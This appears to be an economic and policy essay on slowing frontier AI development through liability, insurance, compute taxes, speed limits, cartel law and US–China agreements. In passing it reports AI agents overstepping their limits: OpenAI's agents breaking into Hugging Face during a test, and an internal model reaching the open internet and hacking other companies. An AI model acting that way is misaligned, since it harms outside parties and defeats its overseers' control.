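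This assumes the developer collects all the benefits of its speed. If customers get some of the benefits, the charge should be lower, as in Choi and colleagues' formula for liability.

In a race, a lab that speeds up also harms its rivals by taking part of the prize from them, and society gains nothing from the transfer. In Gan's calibrated race, slowing the labs to the pace of the common rule would require a charge of about 2.7 percent of a lab's value for each month it gains. Only about 0.2 percentage points of that covers the danger to rivals, and the other 2.5 offset the lab's better chance of winning. Including harm to the public, which Gan leaves out, would raise the 0.2 points. A charge for only the danger to rivals would still help, but the labs would keep competing for the prize.

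### When the developer can't pay

Liability should have the same effect as an advance charge if the developer can pay the damages, because a 1 percent chance of paying $10 billion is an expected cost of $100 million. But a firm can't pay more than it has, and it pays nothing if nobody survives to sue. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 who treats $100,000 of harm like $30,000 of harm. In the table, a developer with $6 billion skips five of the six months, and one with $2 billion skips all six. Weil, a law professor, writes in Noema that once damages would bankrupt a company, it has no financial reason to avoid causing more harm.

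The problem is smaller under a negligence rule, where a firm pays only if it took less than due care. Suppose courts allow firms to skip up to three months. The $6 billion firm gains $180 million if it skips three months and owes nothing for any harm. If it skips five, it gains $300 million but expects to pay $150 million, which leaves it with less, so it stops at three. The $2 billion firm still skips all six. Courts would also have to know that three months is the right standard, and nobody knows the equivalent for frontier AI.

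An advance charge works even for the smaller firm, which can afford $90 million. In principle, it could also cover extinction. At $10 million per life, the value Jones used, the charge for a one-in-a-million chance of killing 8 billion people would be $80 billion. For a 1 percent chance, it would be $800 trillion, several times the world's yearly output. At the probabilities in most of the race models, a corrective tax would amount to a ban because no firm could pay it.

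Shavell also considers requiring firms to hold a minimum level of assets. This would keep out firms that could pay for the expected harm but not for the worst case. For example, a chemical plant might do several million dollars of damage but have expected losses of only $100,000. A rule demanding $2 million in assets would exclude some owners who would be willing to pay the $100,000. Other options are to make parent companies liable, regulate safety directly, or threaten managers with prison. The threat of prison can deter people who have no money left to lose, but not if the accident would also kill those who would prosecute them.

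### Damages for near misses

Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate. When an AI system does limited harm in a way that could have gone much worse, Weil wants courts to make its developer pay punitive damages for the risk of the larger disaster, on top of ordinary compensation.

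*How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a formula for the punitive damages in one case:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA).

N is the expected harm that nobody could compensate, CP is the plaintiff's actual loss, and CT is all the compensable harm the developer should have expected to cause. The last ratio increases the award if precautions against the plaintiff's injury would also have reduced the risk of catastrophe.

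Suppose a system has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people. At $10 million per life, the expected harm from those deaths (N) is $1 billion. The system also has a 2 percent chance of causing a $500 million accident, so the expected harm from the accident (CT) is $10 million. If the accident happens and the last ratio is 1, the punitive damages are $50 billion. Before release, the developer faces a 2 percent chance of owing that amount, so its expected punitive damages are $1 billion, which equals N.

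But few companies could pay $50 billion. In the podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (AXRP, 2024), Weil says that insurance policies tend to top out at around $10 billion. A developer with $10 billion and no insurance would expect to pay only $200 million, so the judgment-proof problem returns. The scheme works much better when near misses are small and common. If the system instead had a 50 percent chance of causing a $20 million accident, CT would be the same but the punitive damages would be only $2 billion. Weil accepts that liability is unlikely to deter developers enough if a catastrophe would probably come without near misses.

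It would also be hard to prove how likely the catastrophe was. If one expert says 1 in 1,000 and another says 1 in 100,000, the first award above could be $500 billion or $5 billion. Weil replies that courts only have to estimate the risk that the developer should have seen in the system at issue, not the overall chance of extinction from AI. Juries can make errors as long as those errors don't consistently lean one way, because developers respond to the average award they expect.

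Random errors in jury awards weaken deterrence, even when juries are right on average, if the developer can't pay the larger awards. Suppose juries are equally likely to award $2 billion or $18 billion. The average award is $10 billion, but a developer with $10 billion expects to pay only $6 billion, because it can pay only $10 billion of the larger award.

Causation can be hard to assign because one company may build a model, a second may adapt it, and a third may sell it. In most US states, the victim can collect full damages from any company found liable, which can then seek contributions from the others. Weil would treat training and releasing advanced AI as abnormally dangerous activities, like blasting with dynamite, so a company responsible for either would be liable even if it had been careful.

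The other problem is that developers might prevent small, embarrassing accidents without making catastrophe less likely, for instance by blocking their agents from contacting companies that might sue. In a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil responds by giving the last ratio in the formula a lot of weight. This is right in principle, but the jury would have to estimate how much a precaution against the accident would have reduced the risk of a catastrophe that never happened.

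Current US law is a further obstacle because punitive damages require malice or recklessness, and courts limit how large they can be relative to compensation. In the example, punitive damages are 100 times as large as compensation.

*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil 2024) disagrees mainly with Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who think tort law should mostly fill gaps until there is proper regulation. Weil prefers liability because it doesn't require the government to know how to make AI safe. Another advantage is that the firm that caused the accident pays the damages, whereas in Tan's model the rivals share the loss, so neither has a reason to wait. But no one can sue over a near miss until it happens, and near misses may come too late to prevent a catastrophe.

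### Insurers as inspectors

Insurance turns a rare, enormous loss into a regular premium. If the premium rises when a developer skips testing, it works like the advance charge in the first example. But developers may not buy insurance voluntarily, because a firm with $2 billion that buys $10 billion of cover is paying to insure $8 billion of losses it would never have to bear.

Requiring insurance fixes this only if insurers can see how careful the developer is. Suppose both firms in the table must insure against the full $10 billion. If the insurer can count the skipped months, the premium rises by the amounts in the third column, and both firms skip three months. If it can't, the premium is the same whatever they do, and both skip six months, which makes the $6 billion firm more dangerous than it was without insurance. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell,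 2005) reaches the same conclusion about when compulsory insurance helps.

Insurers can inspect an AI developer, require precautions, make it pay part of each loss, or refuse to cover it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, a December 2025 study of frontier AI, examines when these measures outweigh the carelessness that insurance encourages. It cites studies of environmental damage that found strong evidence that firms take more risks when they can't pay for the damage, and that compulsory insurance can help. In other fields, insurers have underpriced risks to win customers, or encouraged superficial compliance and helped clients hide information.

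According to the study, insurance is likely to help most with rare, large accidents that hurt people who aren't customers, such as an AI system escaping during testing and committing cybercrimes. These people can't influence the developer by refusing to buy an unsafe product, as customers can. Insurance can't replace the police, because a developer can't buy cover for harm it causes on purpose.

The study recommends that one specialized insurer cover the major frontier AI developers for catastrophic risks. One reason is that safety research can benefit all of them. Suppose a $100 million research project would cut the expected claims against each of three developers by $40 million. No developer would pay for it alone, but an insurer that covered all three would save $120 million in expected claims. A single insurer would also not have to compete for customers by relaxing its standards.

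Ideally, this insurer would be a mutual, owned by its policyholders. If one lab has an accident, the others share the bill, so each has a reason to want strict inspections of its rivals. But sharing the bill weakens each lab's incentive to be careful unless its premium reflects its own risk. A mutual with three members also can't spread losses widely, particularly if the same flaw affects all their systems. The study recommends barring pure captives, which are insurers owned by the company they insure, because a developer would be paying premiums to itself.

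According to the study, such an insurer is unlikely to form without a government mandate. A government could also encourage insurers to take part by agreeing to pay losses above some limit. But if it covers everything above $10 billion for free, the developer and its insurer have no financial reason to prevent a $10 billion accident from becoming a $50 billion one. The study calls the effect of an expected bailout "charity hazard". The government could charge for the cover instead. If the $50 billion accident has a 0.5 percent chance of happening each year, the fair price for covering the $40 billion above the limit is $200 million a year, and the price should rise if the developer becomes less careful. In the US nuclear industry, plant operators already share the cost of a large accident at any plant, and federal law caps what they owe.

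Cristian Trout, who wrote the study, works for a company that underwrites AI risks, although the company didn't fund the research. Trout sets strict conditions, so the study is more than an advertisement for insurance. The biggest limitation is that an insurer has no financial reason to charge for extinction, because nobody would be left to make a claim. Insurance can reduce the risk of extinction only if the precautions it encourages against smaller disasters also make extinction less likely. Weil's near-miss damages depend on the same condition.

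### Proposals in 2025 and 2026

Harvard College (2026) announced a February 2026 talk in which Weil would present a framework combining strict liability, insurance requirements that increase with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities, and punitive damages for uninsurable risks. This combination is better designed than any one of the three alone, since insurance can cover large but survivable accidents and punitive damages can address the remaining risks. Someone would still have to estimate the chance of catastrophe.

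Other proposals from 2025 include Trout's mandate and Benjamin Gil Friedman's paper on shared residual liability for frontier AI firms. Ordinary liability is already in use, and California's November 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI may show how courts treat AI accidents that do little damage.

### The price of compute

Governments could also change what developers pay for computing power, through a tax or a subsidy. In a model by Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, each developer buys compute and divides it between performance and safety. Better performance raises its chance of winning. Its odds of avoiding a disaster are

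A × (safety compute)^α / performance^θ,

and its performance is B × (performance compute)^β. The exponents α and β measure how well safety and performance respond to compute, and θ measures how much harder a stronger system is to make safe.

If compute costs more, developers buy less of it for both purposes. Jensen and colleagues find that this makes identical developers safer if and only if

θ > α / β.

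For example, suppose α and β are both 0.5, which puts the dividing line at θ = 1, and a developer has an 80 percent chance of avoiding a disaster. If cheap compute lets the developer double both kinds of spending, that chance falls to 74 percent when θ is 2 and rises to 83 percent when θ is 0.5. A compute tax would therefore make a disaster less likely in the first case and more likely in the second.

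A discount for one developer also changes the race itself. If the developer is already more productive than its rival, the effect depends on θ and on the size of the discount:

- When θ is fairly high, a discount for the leader is safer than the same discount for its rival. The larger lead takes some pressure off the leader, so it can spend more on safety. At still higher values of θ, giving no discount at all is safest.
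- When θ is low and either developer can cause a disaster, helping the leader is worse than helping its rival, because the rival falls further behind and cuts corners.
- A large enough discount for either developer makes a disaster very unlikely, whatever θ is. Its competitor can barely compete, so the favored developer can afford to concentrate on safety.

The third result depends on the prize being fixed. A lab that also values better AI for its own sake would use some of the cheap compute to improve performance, and real labs surely would too.

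Subsidizing the more careful developer can also backfire. If it thinks safety is only slightly harder to achieve than its rival thinks it is, a subsidy often makes disaster more likely. The subsidy reliably helps only if the rival thinks safety is trivially easy and only the winner can cause a disaster. The results are also mixed when one developer simply thinks it would lose more from a disaster. Subsidizing that developer pushes its less worried rival to cut corners, which can outweigh the extra safety.

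Jensen and colleagues checked these claims by solving the model for many sets of parameters, but did not prove them. Nobody has measured θ for frontier systems. A regulator who doesn't know whether θ is above or below α/β can't tell whether a compute tax would make AI safer or more dangerous.

A regulator that subsidized compute only for safety work would have to check how labs use the chips, because the same chips can train a more capable model. Labs might also respond to the extra safety by going faster, as they do in Gan's model. A tax on all compute applies to harmless uses as well as dangerous ones, much like the uniform tax that Acemoglu and Lensman warn about.

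### A tax or a fixed limit

A tax on speed itself avoids the problem with compute prices, but a regulator could also set a maximum speed. *Prices vs. Quantities* (Weitzman, 1974) is the classic comparison of the two approaches. If the regulator knows everything, a tax and a limit can produce the same result. The results differ when the regulator is wrong about how much slowing down costs firms.

Suppose the regulator sets either a flat tax or a limit to get labs to what it thinks is the best speed. It then turns out that each unit of speed is worth $10 million more to the labs than it thought. The gain from another unit falls by $1 million with each unit they add. The table shows what happens if the harm from another unit rises steeply or gently:

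| Rise in harm from each further unit | Best speed, compared with the target | Loss under a fixed limit | Loss under a flat tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 million | 2 units faster | $10 million | $160 million |
| $1 million | 5 units faster | $25 million | $25 million |
| $0.25 million | 8 units faster | $40 million | $2.5 million |

The limit keeps labs at the original target, which is a little too slow in the first row. The tax lets them go 10 units faster in every row, which is disastrous if the harm rises steeply. In general, the expected advantage of the tax is

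σ² × (c − b) / (2c²),

where b is how steeply the harm from another unit rises, c is how steeply the gain falls, and σ² is the variance of the regulator's error. The advantage is negative whenever b is larger than c. If AI becomes much more dangerous past some threshold, b is very large there and a limit is much better than a flat tax.

Uncertainty about the harm affects the choice between a tax and a limit only if it is correlated with uncertainty about costs. The two could be correlated for AI, because labs may want speed most when they are close to a breakthrough, which may also be when speed is most dangerous. A flat tax would then let them go fastest when the danger is greatest, which strengthens the case for a limit.

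The case for a tax is stronger when there are many independent firms, because those that lose least by slowing down will slow down most. But there are only a few frontier labs, and they use similar technology, so this advantage is probably small. For greenhouse gases, Newell and Pizer find in *Regulating Stock Externalities Under Uncertainty* that a price yields several times the expected net benefits of a limit. Warming depends on gases that have built up over a long time, so each additional ton does about as much harm as the one before. If AI danger also builds up gradually, with no threshold nearby, a tax on speed looks much better.

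Kaplow and Shavell object that the tax doesn't have to be flat. In the first row of the table, the regulator could charge $4 million more for each unit than for the one before. The labs would then stop exactly 2 units above the target, with no loss. A fixed limit is an extreme tax, zero up to the limit and prohibitive beyond it, so a tax schedule that follows the harm, or its average if the harm is uncertain, should do at least as well.

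This argument is convincing for a single firm that can pay the tax. With several labs, the harm from one lab's speed may depend on how fast the others are going, so no lab would know its tax rate until all of them had reported. Kaplow and Shavell think such taxes would still usually work better than limits, but they assume that firms can pay. A lab that expects to go bankrupt if it loses the race may not care about a tax due at the end of the year. Near a dangerous threshold, the right tax also rises so steeply that it is almost the same as a limit.

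## Limits on speed, disclosure and agreements between states

Most of the models represent speed as a single number, but a regulator limiting speed would have to decide what to measure, who measures it and what happens when a lab exceeds the limit. Some labs are in other countries, so the limit's effect would also depend on how those countries respond.

### What to measure

Compute is the easiest thing to count, because training a frontier model occupies a large data center for a long time. But labs keep finding ways to train equally capable systems with less of it. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, then in two years a lab could stay within a fixed limit on training compute and still train a system that would take nine times that limit to train today. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, it would be a hundred times the limit. A regulator would have to keep lowering the limit to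 hold capability steady. A limit on training runs also doesn't cover the compute that AI agents use to do research.

Limits based on capability target the danger more directly, but a lab can test a system's capabilities only after building it. Testing can also be dangerous, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test.

A third option is to measure how much of a lab's research is done by AI. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, lists possible indicators, including how often people review the AI's work, how much compute goes to experiments that AI designed, and how far a lab's internal models are ahead of its public ones. A lab could satisfy the review indicator by paying someone to approve every experiment without reading it. The gap between internal and public models is harder to fake, as long as inspectors can test both.

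### IFP's definition of pacing

More than 1,300 employees signed the July 2026 letter asking for the ability to pace AI research. The letter didn't specify what pacing would involve, so IFP proposes a two-step definition. First, the government would decide which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a lab crossed a threshold, the government would then give it incentives to move staff and compute to other work, such as serving customers, building new applications, or doing research that makes further automation safer, including ways to protect society from what AI can do.

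This is much narrower than a pause. It takes effect only when a lab crosses a threshold, and even then AI could improve much faster than it does now. IFP mainly worries about jumps as large as the one from Anthropic's Mythos model arriving every week or every day.

Suppose the threshold is a capability doubling time of four months, and the capability of a lab's systems is doubling every two. To meet the threshold, the lab must halve its research speed. If quadrupling research compute only doubles research speed, as Gan assumes, the lab must move three quarters of its research compute elsewhere. Moving half would lengthen the doubling time to only 2.8 months.

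In Gan's calibrated race model, a year's delay did far more good when the freed compute went to safety research than when it went to serving customers. IFP's definition allows either use. Serving customers keeps the companies in business and spreads the benefits of AI, but if the danger is anywhere near what Gan assumes, a rule that leaves the choice to the labs would lose most of the delay's benefit.

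The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, would do most of the checking. IFP wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year and let it place staff inside the labs. CAISI would also write the guidelines, with advice from the companies and outside evaluators.

IFP gives no numbers for the thresholds and doesn't specify the incentives. Crossing a threshold would only lead officials to consider moving resources, and the guidelines wouldn't commit anyone in advance. This flexibility is reasonable while the risks are so uncertain, but a lab has little reason to expect its rivals to slow down if officials may decide not to apply a limit. There may be little time to settle these details, since leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated that AI research will be fully automated by 2028, and a simple METR forecast predicts that AI will do over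 99 percent of the tasks by 2032.

### What existing rules cover

None of the main agreements and laws sets a general limit on the speed of AI development. The White House Accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and Gan's model predicts that labs would keep racing under it.

The European Union's AI Act is stronger because it is binding. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must then test the model, protect it from theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can demand information, run its own evaluations, order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine the company up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue. Withdrawal could slow a lab by cutting its income, but it doesn't stop the lab from training the next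 model. A system that a lab uses only for its own research can also fall outside the law, because the duties generally begin when a company puts a model on the European market.

| Rule | Speed | Safety effort | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | No limit | Voluntary internal controls | To an outside auditor |
| EU AI Act | No limit, but the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model | Required for the most capable models | Mostly to the Commission |
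| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | No limit | Companies write their own safety frameworks | Companies publish the frameworks |
| Illinois's audit law | No limit | Outside audits check it | To auditors |

An audit can make a company follow its own safety rules, but it won't slow the company down unless those rules do. The California and New York laws apply to models that companies use only internally, but IFP points out that neither would have required OpenAI to disclose that one of its internal models had reached the open internet and hacked other companies.

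Bills in Congress would go further. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident and require regular confidential reports on the risks of using their models internally. The AI Incident Reporting Act would also require reports on internal models that can, without prompting, substantially speed up or automate AI research. A deadline does little good if the company hasn't noticed the incident. OpenAI, for example, did not at first notice the attack on Hugging Face.

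These reports would mostly go to the government, so they would help a regulator enforce a limit but wouldn't help labs match each other's pace. IFP also wants companies to publish figures on how they divide their compute and how quickly their models are improving. But publication would be voluntary, and a lab secretly speeding up would be the least likely to publish.

### When a pact becomes a cartel

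The labs could instead agree among themselves to slow down. The objection is that cartels do the same. Rivals who agree to hold back new products can save on research and keep charging for the old ones, and they can use safety to justify the agreement.

Suppose two labs agree to delay their next models by a year. Each saves $3 billion in research costs and keeps its place in the market, while customers lose $20 billion in benefits. The delay also removes some chance of an accident that would do $1 trillion of harm to the public. Society gains from the delay only if that chance is above 1.4 percent. The labs gain even if it is zero, so the public can't judge the danger from their willingness to sign.

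US law prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and EU law has a similar ban. Good intentions are a poor defense. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that competing on price would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court ruled that defendants cannot justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful. The rules also cover agreements about technology. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required.

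A lab can pause on its own, as Anthropic did, without breaking these laws. It can also generally respond to a pause it observes, provided there is no agreement behind it. Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy requires only these two actions. Sharing safety research is much less likely to cause legal trouble than agreeing on release dates. Cases in between are harder to judge, such as a chief executive publicly offering to slow down if rivals do the same.

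The best reply to the cartel objection is that a public rule differs from a private pact. A legislature can weigh the customers' $20 billion against the danger and bind labs that would never have signed a pact. Companies may also lobby for such a rule together. IFP's version would let labs move compute from research to customers, increasing the supply of existing AI, whereas a cartel would restrict it.

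A public rule can still protect the companies that helped write it, such as when only the largest can afford to comply. IFP's criteria include not putting more cautious labs at a disadvantage and not concentrating power in a few companies. A threshold that applies only near the frontier would help because most newcomers would be exempt. The objection is therefore a strong argument against letting labs set the pace themselves, but a weaker one against legal limits.

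### When a state that is behind takes more risk

A US law can't bind labs in China. IFP thinks the threat of legal action may be enough to enforce a limit at home, but warns that a purely domestic limit could put US companies at a disadvantage. Whether that disadvantage makes the race more dangerous depends partly on how the trailing country behaves.

*Safety Not Guaranteed: International Races for Risky Technologies* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) studies this using a model of a race in which each state can deploy or wait. A state scores 0 if it wins, −1 if there is a disaster and −e if its rival wins, where e is the enmity between them. Because e is always below 1, both states would rather lose than suffer a disaster.

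A simplified example shows when the laggard would risk deploying early. If it waits, the leader is certain to win safely. If it deploys early, it has a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster and a chance of winning that is 30 percent for a capable laggard and 5 percent for a weak one. Otherwise the leader wins. In the last row, the laggard has caught up and has an even chance of winning if it waits.

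| State | Enmity | Expected loss if it waits | Expected loss if it gambles | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable laggard | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.50 | Gambles |
| Capable laggard | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.35 | Waits |
| Weak laggard | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.65 | Waits |
| Former laggard, now level | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.50 | Waits |

A lagging state is dangerous when it is both hostile and close enough to have a chance. In the full model, the risk falls if such a state catches up, because it no longer needs to gamble. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is too weak to gamble, the risk rises when it catches up.

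This complicates the case for export controls on chips, which IFP would tighten to extend the US lead and buy time. Controls could make the race safer if they leave China far behind, but less safe if they leave it just behind. It isn't clear how far behind China is now. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thinks its chip industry is "probably many years behind", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks China is close enough in AI to believe it can catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

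Stafford and colleagues also find that making a technology safer can increase the overall risk. In one example, with an enmity of 0.3, both states always deploy the most powerful version they can if each attempt has less than about a 17 percent chance of causing a disaster. Above 17 percent, the laggard may hold back, and above 20 percent the leader may too. Lowering the risk of each attempt from 21 to 16 percent could therefore make a disaster more likely, because the states would make many more attempts. This matters less between bitter enemies, who are already taking the risk. The finding assumes that states coordinate on the safest equilibrium, which real rivals may fail to do.

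### A moratorium out of self-interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, argues that whether a state would gain by cheating on a moratorium on superintelligence depends on how bad a catastrophe would be. Many people think a moratorium is hopeless because they assume every state would gain by cheating. In the paper's model, each of two states chooses to race or pause. If a racing state wins, its system has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, whereas there is no danger if a pausing state wins.

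A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 1 − W and a catastrophe −C. W is the winner's advantage, so if W is 1, a safe loss is worth nothing. Δ is the capability gap between the two states, and σ measures how uncertain the outcome is. If both states choose the same policy, the stronger state's odds of winning are e^(Δ/σ) to 1. Racing while the other state pauses multiplies the racer's odds by e^(0.15/σ).

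If its rival pauses, a state prefers to pause too when

C ≥ (W / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × q − 1,

where q is the rival's chance of winning if both choose the same policy. The stronger the rival, the worse the catastrophe has to be before a state will pause.

Suppose that W and C are both 1, so that a catastrophe is as much worse than losing as winning is better. Suppose also that Δ and σ are both 0.2, which gives the leader a 73 percent chance of winning under equal policies. If both states pause, the laggard has a 27 percent chance of a safe win, worth 0.27. If the laggard races while the leader pauses, its chance of winning rises to 44 percent. Winning this way carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, so each win is worth 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.70 on average. Racing is worth 0.31 to the laggard, more than pausing, so it races. The leader still pauses, because pausing is then worth 0.50 to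 it and racing 0.47. The chance of catastrophe is about 7 percent, compared with 15 percent if both race.

Roussel and colleagues call this outcome "subversion", because the laggard takes advantage of the leader's caution. The other three outcomes in their model are "preemption", where both race; "safe harmony", where both pause; and "trust", where each will pause only if it expects the other to. The next table applies their formulas to other values of C, with W and σ unchanged.

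| Cost of catastrophe, C | If the states are level | If one has a 73% chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Preemption | Preemption |
| 1 | Trust | Subversion |
| 2 | Trust | Safe harmony |
| 3 | Safe harmony | Safe harmony |

A smaller winner's advantage (W) makes pausing easier. If W falls from 1 to 0.7, the level C must exceed for evenly matched states to sustain a joint pause falls from 0.76 to 0.23. A lower σ makes pausing harder, because a small gain in speed is then more likely to decide the race. σ measures how far luck can outweigh capability. Roussel and colleagues describe it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible at all, but one of the states always wins in their model.

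The bigger problem is that pausing has so few drawbacks in the model. If both states pause, one of them still gets superintelligence, with the same odds as before and without delay or danger. A real moratorium would postpone the benefits, perhaps for decades, and some danger might remain at the end. Including these drawbacks would raise the value of C at which states are willing to pause.

Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments are coming to see loss of control as more damaging. They cite expert statements, opinion polls and the safety institutes countries have set up since 2023. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. The model depends on what leaders believe, whereas the polls show public concern. In November 2026 President Trump called the technology "almost completely good" and said the United States opposed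 "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

### Does racing provoke racing?

In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may be justified against a rival that is certain to race. But they doubt that any rival is certain to race, because a state can influence what its rivals do.

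Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present the opposing view as a prisoner's dilemma. A state scores 4 if it races alone, 3 if neither races, 2 if both do and 0 if only its rival does. If the rival is 90 percent likely to race when the state races, racing is worth 2.2 on average. Holding back is worth more only if it cuts the rival's chance of racing below about 27 percent. They care about the order of these scores, not their size, but the example suggests that a state needs very strong influence over its rival for that influence alone to justify restraint.

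Their case is stronger when they add the dangers of the race, such as preventive war, which lower the score for racing. People who favor racing often assume that the winner could dominate every other country. If a rival believes this too, it has a reason to attack the leader before the race is over, and that reason is stronger the more decisive it expects the win to be.

### Threats of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025) want to turn this danger into a deterrent. They argue that if one state bids for AI dominance, its rivals will sabotage the project, perhaps starting with covert cyberattacks and going as far as strikes on data centers. Because states would expect this, they argue, none would try. They call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

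Even an unreliable threat of sabotage could deter a state from racing alone. Suppose successful sabotage would cut that state's score from the 4 given above to 1. Racing alone would then be worse on average than joint restraint, which scores 3, if sabotage had more than a one-in-three chance of succeeding.

The threat of sabotage also has to be credible. Suppose a state values letting its rival win at 0, sabotage without war at 2, and war at −20. Sabotage is then worth attempting only if the chance that it starts a war is below about 9 percent. A state that fears losing more would accept a higher chance of war, which makes its threat more credible but also more dangerous.

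Under nuclear deterrence, a state can wait until it is attacked to retaliate, but a state that relies on sabotage must act before its rival succeeds, so it has to guess how close the rival is. If spies mistake an ordinary project for a bid for dominance once every ten years, and each response has a 5 percent chance of starting a war, the risk of war is 0.5 percent a year, or about 5 percent over ten years, even if neither state ever makes a bid. Fear of sabotage might also push states to hide their data centers or finish sooner.

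Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recognize the risk of escalation and suggest setting clear rules for what would trigger each response and building data centers away from cities. These measures would help, but false alarms would remain. Inspections could reduce them, although an attacker could use the inspectors' list of data centers to choose targets. This kind of deterrence might discourage an open rush to build superintelligence, but it looks much less useful against gradual progress, where no single step clearly justifies an attack.

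### The US–China dialogue

An agreement would be less dangerous than mutual threats, but each side would need a way to check that the other was complying. IFP recommends building prototypes of verification technology, including a data center whose activity outsiders could fully verify. It also wants the United States to use its dialogue with China to draft joint guidelines on rapid capability growth and prepare ways to verify compliance.

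The dialogue between the United States and China is far from that. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The next exchange is due by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their separate announcements, which are nearly identical except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence". Bessent later said he also expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

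Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military decision that uses AI. But VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included this, and neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. In China's more general account, Xi called for closer communication to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

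Three days before the meeting, the United States restricted China's remote access to advanced chips, and China objected. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) see the restrictions as one of several tests of the détente. As of early December, it was not publicly clear whether the AI dialogue had held its November session. Trump and Xi were due to hold their fourth meeting of the year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

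The incident channel may be the most useful result so far. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely trigger for a warning would be an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country. Such a warning could stop one government from mistaking a runaway agent for a deliberate attack. But Triolo said both countries would first need rules requiring their companies to report serious incidents, and then a shared threshold for passing those reports on. The bills in Congress would therefore matter for this channel too.

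The American and Chinese militaries already have some experience with this kind of arrangement. Their defense officials held two days of talks on crisis communications in early November, and another group met later that month to discuss avoiding unsafe encounters, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). But progress on a memorandum about preventing accidents has been slow.

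Neither the incident channel nor the military understanding limits how fast either country develops AI, and an accident report may reveal very little about a rival's pace. McGuire thinks the September results may be close to the most the current relationship allows. If he is right, a common speed limit would have to start within one country, probably with a threshold high enough that its labs could accept it without China's agreement.
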